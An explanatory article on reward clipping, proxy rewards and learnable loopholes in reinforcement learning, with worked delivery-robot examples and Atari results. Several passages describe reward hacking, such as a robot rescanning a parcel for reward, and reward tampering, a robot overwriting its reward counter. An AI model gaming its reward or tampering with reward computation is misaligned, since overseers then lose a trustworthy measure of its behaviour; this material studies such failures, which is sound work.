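# Reward clipping and learnable loopholes in reinforcement learning: how penalties lose their force and proxy rewards get exploited

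## Rewards, penalties and what clipping does to them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. Designers choose the scoring rule, which determines what the agent learns, including things they didn't intend. Reward clipping is one common source of problems. Learning algorithms tend to run more steadily on small numbers, so designers limit every score to a narrow range, and a disaster may then be penalised no more than a minor mistake. Learnable loopholes are another source. When designers can't easily measure what they care about, they reward a measurable stand-in, and the agent can learn to obtain the stand-in without achieving the real goal.

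### A delivery robot and its return

Suppose a company trains a robot to carry parcels across town. At every step the robot takes in camera images, picks an action such as turning or braking, and receives a reward, which is a single number. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) defines a policy as a map from each state of the world to a probability distribution over actions. An episode is one delivery attempt, from the depot to wherever the attempt ends, and the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode.

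Many algorithms discount the future. They multiply a reward that lies k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value. Because chance affects every trip, the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, the average over many episodes. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out that two discount factors can lead to different "optimal" policies, with no clear way to say which is better. The arithmetic below sets γ to 1, as Knox and colleagues do when they compare whole drives, so the return is a plain sum of the rewards.

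Suppose a delivered parcel is worth 10 to a company, a crash costs it 1000, and nothing else matters. The true reward, which measures what the designer wants, is then +10 for a delivery, −1000 for a crash and 0 otherwise. In real projects, the true reward is seldom this easy to specify. According to Knox and colleagues, a driving reward would have to weigh progress, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. Designers therefore often train on something simpler. Any reward the agent trains on in place of the true reward is a proxy reward. This includes a clipped copy of the true reward, though designers rarely think of it as a proxy.

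### Clipping rewards, gradients and ratios

Clipping replaces any number outside a fixed range by the nearest end of the range. For a range from −c to c, the formula is

clip(r) = max(−c, min(c, r)).

With c = 1, the robot's +10 becomes 1 and its −1000 becomes −1, while a reward of 0.1 stays as it is. The practice goes back to *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), which trained the same network design on seven video games with very different score scales. Small, uniform rewards let the researchers use one learning rate for all seven. Their rule went further than the formula. They set every positive reward to 1 and every negative one to −1, so a reward of 0.1 would have become 1. They warned that the agent could no longer tell rewards of different sizes apart. Castro points out that rewards of 1 and 1000 look identical to such an agent even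 when they come from very different situations. The practice continues in *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026), which trains its Atari agents on rewards of −1, 0 and 1 and reports their results in raw game scores.

Agarwal, Hope and Sycara (2018) encountered both the benefit and the drawback of clipping in *Learning Time-Sensitive Strategies in Space Fortress*. In their game the agent flies a ship, earns 100 for destroying a fortress, loses 100 when the ship dies and loses 2 for each missile it fires. With these rewards, the network's predicted returns swung so widely that training became unstable, so they clipped the rewards at −1 and 1. Losing a ship and firing a missile then carried the same penalty. They corrected this by hand, lowering the missile penalty to 0.05 and adding a bonus of 2, after clipping, for destroying a fortress. The penalty for a death now equalled that for 20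 missiles (50 in the original game), which was enough for the agent to learn that dying was worse.

The same experiment used two other operations that go by the name of clipping, and they are easy to confuse with reward clipping. A gradient is the set of adjustments that a batch of experience would make to the network's parameters, and gradient clipping caps its size; Agarwal and colleagues capped it at 0.5 so that a few outlying samples could not wreck the network. The other operation belongs to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm. PPO computes a ratio u, the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and maximises

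min(u·A, clip(u, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A),

where A, the advantage, estimates how much better the action turned out than expected and ε is a small constant. For a good action, the objective stops rising once u passes 1+ε, so a single round of training has no reason to push the action's probability further. In a related scheme for language models, *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) shows the effect term by term: past the limit, a sample's contribution to the reward gradient drops to zero, and the reward stays what it was.

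Neither ratio clipping nor gradient clipping changes the stated reward. A crash penalty of −1000 still counts as −1000, and the ranking of policies by expected return stays the same. But both can change what an agent learns. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) trained a mathematics model on random rewards and found that its policy's entropy, a measure of how widely its choices spread, rose when ratio clipping was turned off. Gradient clipping may likewise reduce how much an agent learns from a rare crash. An agent that drives recklessly for that reason has failed to optimize its reward function, whereas a reckless agent trained on clipped rewards may be doing exactly what its reward function specifies.

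### The price of a crash

How much risk should the robot accept? Standing still in the depot returns 0. An attempt returns g with probability 1−q and −C with probability q, so its expected return is (1−q)g − qC. This is greater than 0 when q(g+C) is smaller than g, that is, when

q < g/(g+C).

The right-hand side is the indifference point, the probability of failure at which the attempt and the safe alternative have equal expected value. It is a special case of an equation from utility theory that Knox and colleagues use to audit published reward functions for self-driving cars.

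With g = 10 and C = 1000, the limit is 10/1010, or about 1%. A well-trained robot stays in the depot when the chance of a crash is 2% and sets out when it is 0.5%. Clipping the reward and the penalty to the range −1 to 1 raises the limit to 1/2. The robot then sets out even when the chance of a crash is 49%, because that maximizes its expected clipped reward.

Splitting the delivery reward into small parts makes the problem worse. Suppose the danger is at a crossing just outside the depot, and the robot receives a reward of 0.1 for each of the 100 metres beyond it. The delivery is still worth 10 in total, but clipping cuts the crash penalty to −1 and leaves the small rewards unchanged, so the robot's limit rises to 10/11, about 91%. The table gives the limit under this and other treatments of the same two outcomes.

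| Treatment of the rewards | Return for a delivery | Return for a crash | Highest acceptable risk of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 10 | −1000 | 1% |
| Everything multiplied by 0.001 | 0.01 | −1 | 1% |
| Clipped to −1 and 1, goal paid at once | 1 | −1 | 50% |
| Clipped to −1 and 1, goal paid as 100 rewards of 0.1 | 10 | −1 | 91% |
| Only penalties clipped, at −1, goal paid at once | 10 | −1 | 91% |
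| Every reward set to 1 or −1, goal paid as 100 rewards | 100 | −1 | 99% |

For the robot, clipping only the penalties is worse than clipping both penalties and rewards, because the penalties shrink while the reward for reaching the goal keeps its full size. Designers do use penalty-only clipping. *LongR* (2026), a method for training language models to reason over long texts, tests a version in which a reward that otherwise has no lower limit is clipped at −1. That setting involves nothing like a crash, and whether the clipping does harm depends on what the large negative rewards represented.

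The figures also depend on the robot crashing before it has collected any reward. If the danger is in the last metre instead, a robot with clipped rewards has already collected 9.9 when it loses 1. Its return is 8.9, so a trip certain to end in a crash scores higher than staying in the depot. Without clipping, the same trip returns −990.1.

Clipping still leaves the robot some reason for care. If it must choose between a route with a 5% risk of a crash and one with a 0.1% risk, and the delivery reward comes immediately, the clipped rewards still favour the safer route, with an expected return of 0.998 against 0.90. But the margin is only about 0.1, compared with 49.5 under the original rewards. If the safer route is longer and each extra minute carries a small penalty, a total time penalty of 0.1 is enough to make the robot prefer the dangerous route under clipped rewards, though it would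 be negligible under the original ones. The damage from clipping therefore depends heavily on what else the reward function contains, and small terms gain the most influence because clipping leaves them unchanged.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant does none of this. If k is the constant, the limit becomes kg/(kg+kC), and k cancels. The same holds for any pair of policies, since each return is a sum of rewards and every sum grows or shrinks by the factor k. Clipping has no such factor. It divides the crash by 1000, the delivery by 10 and a reward of 0.1 by 1, so the exchange rates between outcomes change. (Adding a constant to every reward is no safe substitute either: it pays the agent for longer or shorter episodes.)

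Clipping can also make an agent too timid. In the Atari game Pitfall, penalties can be as small as −1, while treasures are worth between 2,000 and 5,000. Clipping makes a penalty the same size as the reward for a treasure, and because penalties are common and treasures rare, an agent learns to avoid penalties and little else. *Go-Explore* (2019), which introduced a method for games where rewards are hard to find, dropped clipping for this game and instead multiplied all rewards by 0.001, which kept their proportions and brought them into a range similar to that of clipped rewards.

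Designers still clip rewards, even though scaling them works and is harmless, because a constant that suits one game is wrong for the next, and they may not know in advance how large the rewards will get. *Go-Explore* kept clipping in every game except Pitfall because it makes settings easier to share across games. Reward normalisation aims to avoid the need to choose a constant by having the algorithm find the scale from the statistics of the rewards or learning targets. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) introduced one such method, Pop-Art, with the stated aim of removing clipping and so uncovering the true rewards. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues proposed another in *Return-based Scaling* (2021). They object to clipping because it "does not preserve the semantics of the original problem" and can put the best policy out of reach. They are right in principle, but the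 loss may be slight in a game where all rewards are roughly the same size.

Clipping can also let an agent gain reward without achieving anything. With c = 1, a robot that drops three parcels at once receives −1 instead of −3. If it then picks them up one by one for +1 each, it ends where it began with a return of +2. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identified the same asymmetry in a clipped reward for progress, although they saw no agent learn to exploit it.

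### Flawed rewards and poor learners

A reward function has a specification failure if maximising it would produce behaviour that the designer does not want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes the typical result as a solution that is literally valid but misses the designer's intent. Bad behaviour alone is weak evidence of a specification failure, because agents also behave badly when they have learned poorly.

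If the robot keeps crashing, it may have failed to optimise its reward, or the reward itself may favour the risk. Suppose it has one route, crashes on 5% of its trips, and keeps driving. If it trained on +10 for a completed trip and −1000 for a crash, its expected return is 9.5 − 50 = −40.5 per trip, and it could have had 0 by staying in the depot. The reward function favours the right choice and the robot has failed to find it, so more training or a better algorithm may help. If it trained on the clipped rewards of +1 and −1, its expected return is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, which beats staying put. The robot has then made the best choice under its training reward, and better training would only make it more reliable at taking a risk that the company rejects. The robot behaves the same way in both cases, so one has to compute returns under the training reward to tell them apart. Researchers often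 don't report those returns. Knox and colleagues closely examined eight self-driving papers with shaped rewards (rewards for intermediate behaviour, added to speed up learning), and only three reported the return of the policies they trained. This made it hard to say whether frequent collisions came from imperfect optimisation or from the reward function itself.

Knox and colleagues define a learnable loophole as a pattern of undesirable behaviour that appears in trained policies because the reward function encourages it. To test for one, they propose taking an observed episode that contains the behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove the behaviour, and comparing the estimated returns of the two versions. If the original scores higher, there is probably a loophole. Suppose the company cannot observe deliveries directly and pays the robot 1 each time it scans a parcel at a customer's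 door. The robot scans the same parcel five times and drives off with it, for a return of 5. The edited episode, in which it scans the parcel once and leaves it on the step, returns only 1, which suggests a loophole. If the edited episode had scored higher, the repeated scanning would more likely be due to incomplete training.

Most of the literature calls such behaviour reward hacking or specification gaming. Knox and colleagues dislike both terms because they imply that the agent is at fault, when it has correctly optimised a flawed measure. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also distinguishes reward gaming, where the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, from reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. Scanning one parcel five times is gaming, whereas a robot that overwrote the counter that totals its rewards would be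 tampering, which a better rule about scans would not prevent.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. The true reward multiplied by a positive constant meets this condition because it ranks every policy as the original does. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies that may choose actions at random, two reward functions that rank policies differently can meet the condition only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. Nearly every proxy can therefore be hacked in principle, but the proof covers a great many policies that no training run would ever reach, so it doesn't show which hacks an agent will find in practice.

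## Atari agents trained on clipped scores

Reward clipping became standard practice through Atari games, where researchers have since compared it with its alternatives game by game. Mnih and colleagues started the practice in 2013 with an agent called the deep Q-network (DQN), which they developed further in 2015. Before clipping, the agent's reward at each moment was the change in the game's score.

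### One step size for very different scores

DQN trains a neural network to estimate, for each available action, the discounted return that will follow it. After every step the algorithm computes a target,

Y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

which adds the reward just received to the discounted value that the network currently gives the best action in the next situation. Training then moves the old estimate towards the target. The gap between the two is the temporal-difference error, and a setting called the step size determines how far a gap of a given size moves the network's parameters.

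Atari games award points on very different scales. A rally in Pong is worth 1 point, while a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. According to *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, updates to the network's last layer grow in proportion to the training targets, but updates to the layers below grow with the square of the targets, because both the error and the last layer's weights scale with them. Doubling every score therefore quadruples the lower-layer updates, and scores 1,000 times larger make those updates a million times larger. Without clipping, one step size could hardly work for such different games. The 2015 agent clipped temporal-difference errors as well as rewards.

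The same analysis includes gradient measurements from Double DQN, a refined version of DQN, on 57 games. For each game, the researchers took the median gradient size over all of training. With raw rewards, the medians for 95% of the games spanned more than six orders of magnitude, so any single step size was far too large for some games or far too small for others. Clipping narrowed the range to almost four orders of magnitude. Pop-Art, the researchers' own normalisation method, narrowed it to less than two, with medians between roughly 1 and 20.

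Clipping leaves such a wide spread because it evens out the size of rewards but not how often they arrive. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) makes this point and reports that, when the agent trained on raw scores, the running average of returns passed 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never exceeded 15 in Bowling. Dividing each game's scores by a suitable constant wouldn't keep returns on a similar scale, because in Crazy Climber and Q*bert the average also moved through several orders of magnitude during training as the agent improved.

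### Counting scores instead of adding them

In most Atari games nearly every non-zero reward is at least 1 in size. Clipping then turns each gain into +1 and each loss into −1, so the undiscounted return becomes

(number of gains) − (number of losses).

An agent that maximises the clipped return tries to score as often as possible, whatever each score is worth. Dann and Thangarajah (2021) note in *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* that a strike in Bowling then looks no better than hitting a single pin. A strike may even look worse if the score updates after every ball, because it ends the frame and earns a clipped return of 1, while two balls that each topple one pin earn 2.

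Ms. Pac-Man is the usual example of the harm clipping does, though a later result weakens it. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, the clipped Double DQN agent did not favor ghosts over pellets and averaged 2,711 points. The Pop-Art agent, trained on the real scores, learned to hunt ghosts and averaged 4,964, compared with 6,952 for the human tester. Schaul and colleagues later trained a different agent on both clipped and unclipped rewards and found that in Ms. Pac-Man, as in Alien, the policy that pursued clipped rewards could reach the higher total score.

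In Time Pilot the same Pop-Art agent did worse than the clipped one, scoring 4,870 points against 8,339. It learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which gives many points and opens the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer and scored more over a whole game. The researchers partly blamed discounting. With γ at 0.99, both agents took account of only the next dozen or so seconds, and over that time going after the mothership is attractive even if it shortens the game. The discount factor, like clipping, departs from the true objective, and it probably contributed to the lower score of the agent with the more accurate reward.

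### Pop-Art

Pop-Art stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". It lets the network learn from targets of a manageable size while the agent goes on comparing actions in points. Each update has four steps:

1. Compute the target Y from the raw, unclipped reward.
2. Update a running average of the targets, μ ← (1−β)μ + βY, and one of their squares, ν ← (1−β)ν + βY², where β is a small constant. The scale is σ = √(ν − μ²).
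3. Adjust the weights w and the offset b of the network's last layer to cancel the change of scale: w ← (σ_old/σ_new)·w and b ← (σ_old·b + μ_old − μ_new)/σ_new. Every prediction, converted back to points, is now exactly what it was before step 2.
4. Train the network towards the normalised target (Y − μ)/σ. Multiplying the output by σ and adding μ gives the prediction in points.

Because the statistics change before the network does, a huge target can't produce an equally huge update. The normalised target's magnitude never exceeds √((1−β)/β), which is about 100 for β = 0.0001, whatever the rewards are. Suppose the delivery robot's targets have averaged 0 with a scale of 10, and its first crash then produces a target of −1000. The scale rises to about 14, and the network trains on a target of about −71. This is still very large compared with the target for an ordinary delivery, which would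 be about 0.7.

The method works much worse without step 3. In one test, a small network had to convert binary numbers into integers between 0 and 1,023, with the number 65,535 included once every thousand examples. Rescaling the targets without step 3 let each outlier spoil the network's answers for ordinary numbers. Plain training avoided this only with a small step size, which made it learn the ordinary numbers slowly. With all four steps, the network learned quickly and stayed accurate after the outliers.

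Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge, where both agents scored 0. On a scale where random play is 0% and the human tester is 100%, the researchers report a median difference of +0.4% and a mean difference of +34% in favour of Pop-Art. The mean deserves little weight because it doesn't follow from the published scores. In Video Pinball, the clipped agent scored 309,942 and the Pop-Art agent 56,287, while the human and random scores differ by only 1,411 points. Under the stated formula, that game alone contributes a difference of about −18,000%, enough to make the average over all 57 games negative. The median and the count of games support a more modest conclusion, that Pop-Art roughly matched clipping overall but changed the results of individual games a great deal. In Centipede, the clipped agent scored 5,409 and the Pop-Art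 agent 49,066, while in Star Gunner they scored 60,142 and 589. The agents without reward clipping also had no clipping of temporal-difference errors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward clipping.

The difference is much clearer when one network has to learn every game at once, because games with large returns then dominate the shared parameters. Hessel and colleagues trained IMPALA, an agent that learns from many copies of its environments in parallel, on all 57 games with a single set of weights. These are their median scores on the same human scale:

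| Agent | Trained on clipped rewards | Trained on raw rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| IMPALA with Pop-Art | 110.7% | 107.0% |

(The paper's text gives the last figure as 101%.) Removing clipping without normalisation stopped the agent from learning anything in at least half of the games, but clipping made little difference when the agent used Pop-Art. Pop-Art also nearly doubled the score of the agent that kept clipping, which fits the observation that games still differ in how often they give rewards after clipping.

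### Skiing and the missed gates

Skiing is the Atari game where clipping ought to do the most obvious damage. The agent steers down a slope and should pass through a series of gates. It loses points for time throughout the run but is penalized for missed gates only at the end.

Suppose the agent loses 100 points for each second it takes and 500 points for each of the course's 20 gates it misses. The game runs at 60 frames a second and DQN repeats each action for four frames, so the agent chooses 15 actions a second. A careful run that takes 40 seconds and passes every gate scores −4,000. A straight run that takes 30 seconds and misses every gate loses 3,000 points for time and 10,000 for the gates, for a total of −13,000. The careful run's raw score is 9,000 points higher.

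After clipping, each action gives a reward of −1, because the time penalty is about 6.7 points per action and clipping limits it to 1. The careful run's return is −600. The straight run's is −450 for time and at most −1 more for the gates, so missing all 20 adds no more than one action's time penalty. Clipping therefore favours the straight run by about 149. The ranking reverses whenever the unclipped time penalty is at least 1 point per action and missing the gates saves more than one action.

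This incentive is only calculated, and the published scores don't show an agent acting on it. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* reports raw Skiing scores averaging −9,022 for the clipped agent and −13,585 for the Pop-Art agent, compared with −17,098 for random play and −4,337 for the human tester. The clipped agent did better than the one trained on the true score. If an agent loses 500 points for each missed gate, the clipped agent can't usually have missed all 20, since it would lose 10,000 points for that alone. We can't tell from a total score which gates an agent passed, or whether it steered for them.

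Discounting probably explains part of the Pop-Art agent's failure. With γ at 0.99, a penalty 450 actions away counts for about 1.1% of its size. At the top of the slope, missing a gate therefore counts as a loss of about 5.4 points, less than the agent loses to elapsed time during one action. The raw reward provides the right incentive, but little of it remains after discounting when the agent reaches the first gates.

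Schaul and colleagues list Skiing and Bowling among the games that clipping makes impossible to solve. They found that Skiing is also hard because every return is heavily negative, while networks normally start with predictions near zero. Their agent could need 500 million frames before its average prediction was accurate. When they started the network's predictions at the average return, the agent passed human level within 2 billion frames. Agent57, an earlier agent built to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games, needed 78 billion. An agent that receives the real penalties can therefore learn Skiing, though it also needed changes other than removing the clipping.

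### The case for clipping

*On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019) found that clipping rewards worked significantly better on Atari overall than normalising targets with Pop-Art, although Pop-Art did much better in several games, including Centipede. The paper tested an agent that used Pop-Art and learned its own discount factor and how long to repeat each action, then replaced these parts one at a time with the hand-made rules that Atari researchers normally use. The other learned parts generally matched the hand-made rules or came close. Training on raw rewards with neither clipping nor Pop-Art did very badly, even though the agent already used gradient clipping and an optimiser that adapts to the size of the gradients. The researchers suspect that counting how often an agent scores is a good rule for many Atari games, and that it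 may also affect how the agent explores and how much risk it takes.

They then tested the fully adaptive agent on 28 simulated control tasks, where it did much better than an agent with all the hand-made rules. This result is good evidence for the adaptive parts as a group but weak evidence against clipping, because all rewards in those tasks lie between 0 and 1, so clipping at 1 doesn't change them.

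Schaul and colleagues obtained a similar result with a stronger agent. Among the versions that learned a single value estimate, the clipped one performed best overall, though with only one training run per game. They also built an agent with ten estimates, five for raw rewards and five for clipped ones. Before each episode, a selection rule picked the estimate most likely to produce a high raw score. The agent could therefore use clipped estimates where counting rewards works and switch to raw ones where they score higher. A designer worried about rare disasters could use the same arrangement if the disasters occur often enough during training to show up in the raw scores.

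*Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (Zhang, Wang and Gao, 2026) helps to explain why limiting penalties makes learning easier. Zhang and colleagues used PPO to train simulated robots to reach a position and hold it. Designers of such tasks usually add a penalty on the square of the robot's speed, β·v². PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to predict returns by minimising its squared error. A few moments of extreme speed produce very large negative returns, and squaring the errors makes those moments dominate the critic's training. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced v² with min(v², 4) and left the rest of the reward unchanged. The table gives their results for a two-link pendulum that must swing upright and for a seven-joint arm. The first row for each robot has no speed penalty, and the other rows use β = 1.

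| Robot | Speed penalty | Longest time held in position | Critic's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | none | 6.87 s | 320 |
| Pendulum | uncapped | 0.018 s | 26,500,000 |
| Pendulum | capped at 4 | 5.72 s | 1,040 |
| Arm | none | 14.58 s | 0.495 |
| Arm | uncapped | 0.008 s | 1,090 |
| Arm | capped at 4 | 9.46 s | 149 |

These figures each come from a single training run, but averages over five runs show the same improvement. Part of the fall in the critic's error is automatic, because smaller returns tend to produce smaller errors. The time the robot held its position is better evidence, because success required the right position and a low speed regardless of the training reward.

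The cap helped because the designer did not ultimately care about the speed penalty. Both robots did best without one, because they could learn to brake from the position reward alone, although a very small speed penalty did help when the arm's target left one direction of motion unspecified. Capping such a penalty therefore loses little. But if the extreme sample is a crash, the cap works against the designer by removing the influence that would have taught the agent to avoid crashing.

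Atari games seldom expose this danger because many agents treat the loss of a life as the end of the episode. Dying then deprives the agent of any reward it would have collected afterward. Clipping preserves this loss but measures it in scoring events, so an agent that could have scored 50 more times loses 50 by dying. By contrast, clipping would have shrunk an explicit death penalty of −50 to −1. Good Atari results with clipping are therefore weak evidence about tasks that penalize a disaster with one large negative reward, such as the version of Space Invaders with an added catastrophe penalty.

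### Squashing, scaling and large penalties

Among agents that learn from raw scores, value squashing had become the dominant method by 2021, according to Dann and Thangarajah, and Agent57 is one of its users. The agent keeps the raw rewards but trains its network on compressed returns, using

h(x) = sign(x)·(√(|x|+1) − 1) + εx,

where ε is a small positive constant. To form a target, it converts the network's prediction back to points, adds the reward, and compresses the sum again. Symlog, which the DreamerV3 agent uses for its predictions, compresses more strongly, with sign(x)·ln(|x|+1).

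Both functions always increase, so value squashing doesn't change the ranking of actions when each action's outcome is certain. It can change the ranking when outcomes are random, because a network trained with squared error on compressed returns learns the average of the compressed values, and a rare disaster counts for less in that average than it should. The table applies this to the delivery robot. The last column gives the indifference point, and the squashing row omits the small εx term.

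| Method | A delivery counts as | A crash counts as | Highest acceptable risk of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards, Pop-Art or return-based scaling | 10 | −1000 | 1% |
| Value squashing | 2.3 | −30.6 | 7% |
| Symlog, averaged after compression | 2.4 | −6.9 | 26% |
| Clipping to −1 and 1 | 1 | −1 | 50% |
| Asymmetric squashing | 5 | −0.3 | 94% |

So value squashing makes the robot about seven times as tolerant of crashes as its designer intended, which is a large error but far smaller than the one from clipping. An agent can avoid this error, even with symlog, by predicting a probability for each of many possible returns and averaging the returns on the original scale, weighted by those probabilities. Dann and Thangarajah note another drawback of using logarithms inside the target, as value squashing does. The proof that repeated updates settle on a stable answer no longer applies,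 because the inverse of the logarithm grows too steeply.

The last row describes a rule that Hessel and colleagues took from the original IMPALA agent and used for the three-dimensional DeepMind Lab tasks. To encourage exploration, the rule passes each reward through tanh, a function that levels off at −1 and 1, and then multiplies gains by 5 and losses by 0.3. If a designer used the same rule to train a robot that could really crash, the robot would accept almost any risk.

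Return-based scaling, the method of Schaul and colleagues, divides every temporal-difference error by a single number σ, where

σ² = Var(R) + Var(γ)·E(G²).

R is the reward, G is the return, and γ counts as a variable because it drops to 0 at the end of an episode. The statistics cover all of the agent's experience. The method divides all errors by the same σ, so a crash keeps its size relative to a delivery, but a large penalty raises σ and makes every other error smaller. A penalty of −1000 that occurs once in 10,000 steps, for example, adds about 100 to the variance of the rewards and pushes σ to at least 10, so a reward of 0.1 contributes an error of no more than 0.01. The method made no meaningful difference to scores in an agent with a single value estimate, which Schaul and colleagues attribute mainly to Adam, a common optimiser that already adjusts each parameter's update to the usual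 size of its gradient. It helped a great deal in the agent with ten estimates.

Pop-Art preserves the proportions too, but it follows recent experience, and that can make it unstable when penalties are rare and huge. Asterix happens to provide a test. Its score counter has six digits and returns to zero at 1,000,000, which the agent receives as a one-step reward of −1,000,000. Pop-Art's scale jumped in response and the agent's performance collapsed repeatedly, while return-based scaling stayed stable. The best policy on the raw reward is to stop scoring just before the counter turns over. Under clipping the turnover costs 1, as much as the agent gains from a single score, so it has every reason to carry on. (A human player would probably be proud of turning the counter over, so here the raw reward isn't a perfect measure either.)

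Large rewards can keep an agent from learning from small ones in the same way. Dann and Thangarajah built a game that starts as Pong and switches to Atlantis, where rewards are about 1,000 times larger, once the player has scored 10 points. Agents trained with Pop-Art made no real progress beyond the Pong stage, probably because the first rewards from Atlantis inflated the scale and left almost no learning signal for Pong. Agents trained with value squashing got somewhat further. Both methods failed in a version of Pong where the rewards doubled with each point the player scored.

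Their own method, Spectral DQN, keeps the training targets small without discarding the size of the reward. It splits each reward into components between −1 and 1, each covering a wider range of reward than the last. If the ranges have widths of 1, 2, 4 and so on, a reward of 6.5 fills the first two components completely and 87.5% of the third. Twenty-one components cover rewards of up to about 2 million in either direction. The network learns a separate return for each component, and the agent chooses actions by multiplying these returns by the widths and adding the results. A penalty of −1000 therefore counts in full when the agent chooses an action, although each return the network learns is built from rewards between −1 and 1. Spectral DQN made considerable progress in both constructed games. On six ordinary Atari games, it clearly beat both value squashing and Pop-Art in three and lost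 to one of those methods in one.

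## Penalties for catastrophes in three Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether agents could learn to play three Atari games well without causing catastrophes. Researchers don't normally mind how often Atari agents die, so the team chose one kind of event in each game to count as catastrophic. In their main method, a person, and later a program, blocked dangerous actions before they happened. They compared this with a simpler baseline, in which a person blocked every catastrophe for an initial period, after which the agent could act freely but lost reward for each catastrophe it caused.

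### What counted as a catastrophe

| Game | Catastrophe | Algorithm | Rewards | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | A3C | Raw score | Best return plus 46 |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | Double DQN | Clipped to −1 or 1 | 1 |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on level 1 | A3C | Score divided by 100 | Best return plus 15,000 |

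The best return is the highest score an agent reached without oversight. A3C adjusts the policy directly from recent experience, while Double DQN stores past experience and replays it.

Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that an agent can avoid at the last moment. In Pong, a paddle near the forbidden zone only has to move up to avoid it, which takes little skill. The game's normal rules don't penalize entering the zone, so the added penalty is the agent's only reason to stay out.

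In Pong and Road Runner the penalty was larger than the most an agent could earn in an episode. An agent could therefore never gain by causing a catastrophe on purpose in order to score more afterwards, though it could still gain by taking a small risk of one. A perfect game of Pong scores 21, so the penalty was at most 67, and a 1% chance of incurring it lowers the expected return by at most 0.67. An agent that maximises its expected return would accept that risk to gain a point.

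Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The penalties greatly reduced the totals, but the rate of catastrophes did not appear to be approaching zero in any of the three games.

### A penalty no larger than one score

In Space Invaders, Saunders and colleagues couldn't make the penalty as large as they wanted. Their Double DQN agent clipped its rewards, as DQN does to handle games with different scoring scales, and they say clipping makes it impossible for a penalty to exceed the total discounted return.

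A short calculation shows how far short it falls. The agent's discount factor was 0.99. Suppose it scores once every 20 steps, starting 20 steps from now. Its future play is then worth

0.99²⁰ + 0.99⁴⁰ + 0.99⁶⁰ + … = 0.818/(1 − 0.818) ≈ 4.5,

while a catastrophe costs 1. Future play is worth more than 1 for any agent that scores more often than about once every 69 steps, or 4.6 seconds of play, so the remark holds for any agent that plays reasonably well.

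An agent that shoots a barrier usually keeps most of its future play, so its incentive depends on how much the shot improves that play. If one shot let it score every 16 steps instead of every 20, the value of its future play would rise from 4.5 to 5.7, and a penalty of 1 wouldn't deter it. Such a gain is conceivable because a player can shoot a slit through the barriers and attack from behind it. But Saunders and colleagues didn't see their agent use this strategy, so the small penalty may not be why the catastrophes continued. The agent also still acted randomly 1% of the time, and some of those actions would have been shots at a barrier.

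The researchers suggest that Pop-Art could let DQN use larger penalties, but they warn that learning algorithms may still handle extreme outliers badly. Pop-Art's repeated collapses in Asterix support this warning. Larger penalties would not have been enough to stop the catastrophes, since catastrophes also continued in the two games with unclipped rewards.

### Why the Pong agent went back

After the Pong agent had mastered the game, the probability that it would choose a catastrophic action kept varying between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3. Saunders and colleagues wanted to know whether the agent entered the catastrophic zone by chance, since A3C draws actions at random from the policy, or because further training had made it forget the danger. They took an agent with a program that blocked and penalised its catastrophic actions, and counted how many it attempted per episode under four conditions.

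| Training | Actions drawn at random from the policy | Most probable action every time |
|---|---|---|
| Continued | 0.012 | 0.079 |
| Stopped | 0.003 | 0 |

The agent attempted catastrophes more often when it always took the most probable action, which suggests that chance wasn't the main cause. Stopping the training cut the attempts by three quarters when the agent chose actions with some randomness, and to zero when it always took the most probable one. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the agent forgets, and the figures support this, although some attempts with random actions probably were due to chance. Stopping the training also removes every other effect of continued learning, including that of a term in A3C's objective that favours varied choices, so the test can't show that forgetting is the only cause.

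*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) explains why an agent can return to a dangerous action after learning to avoid it. An agent that keeps a separate table entry for every state never loses what it has learned about a dangerous one, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so any update for one situation can change its output in others. While the agent still causes catastrophes, penalties correct those changes. Once it learns to avoid catastrophes, the penalties stop, and further training can gradually undo what it learned until it tries the dangerous action again.

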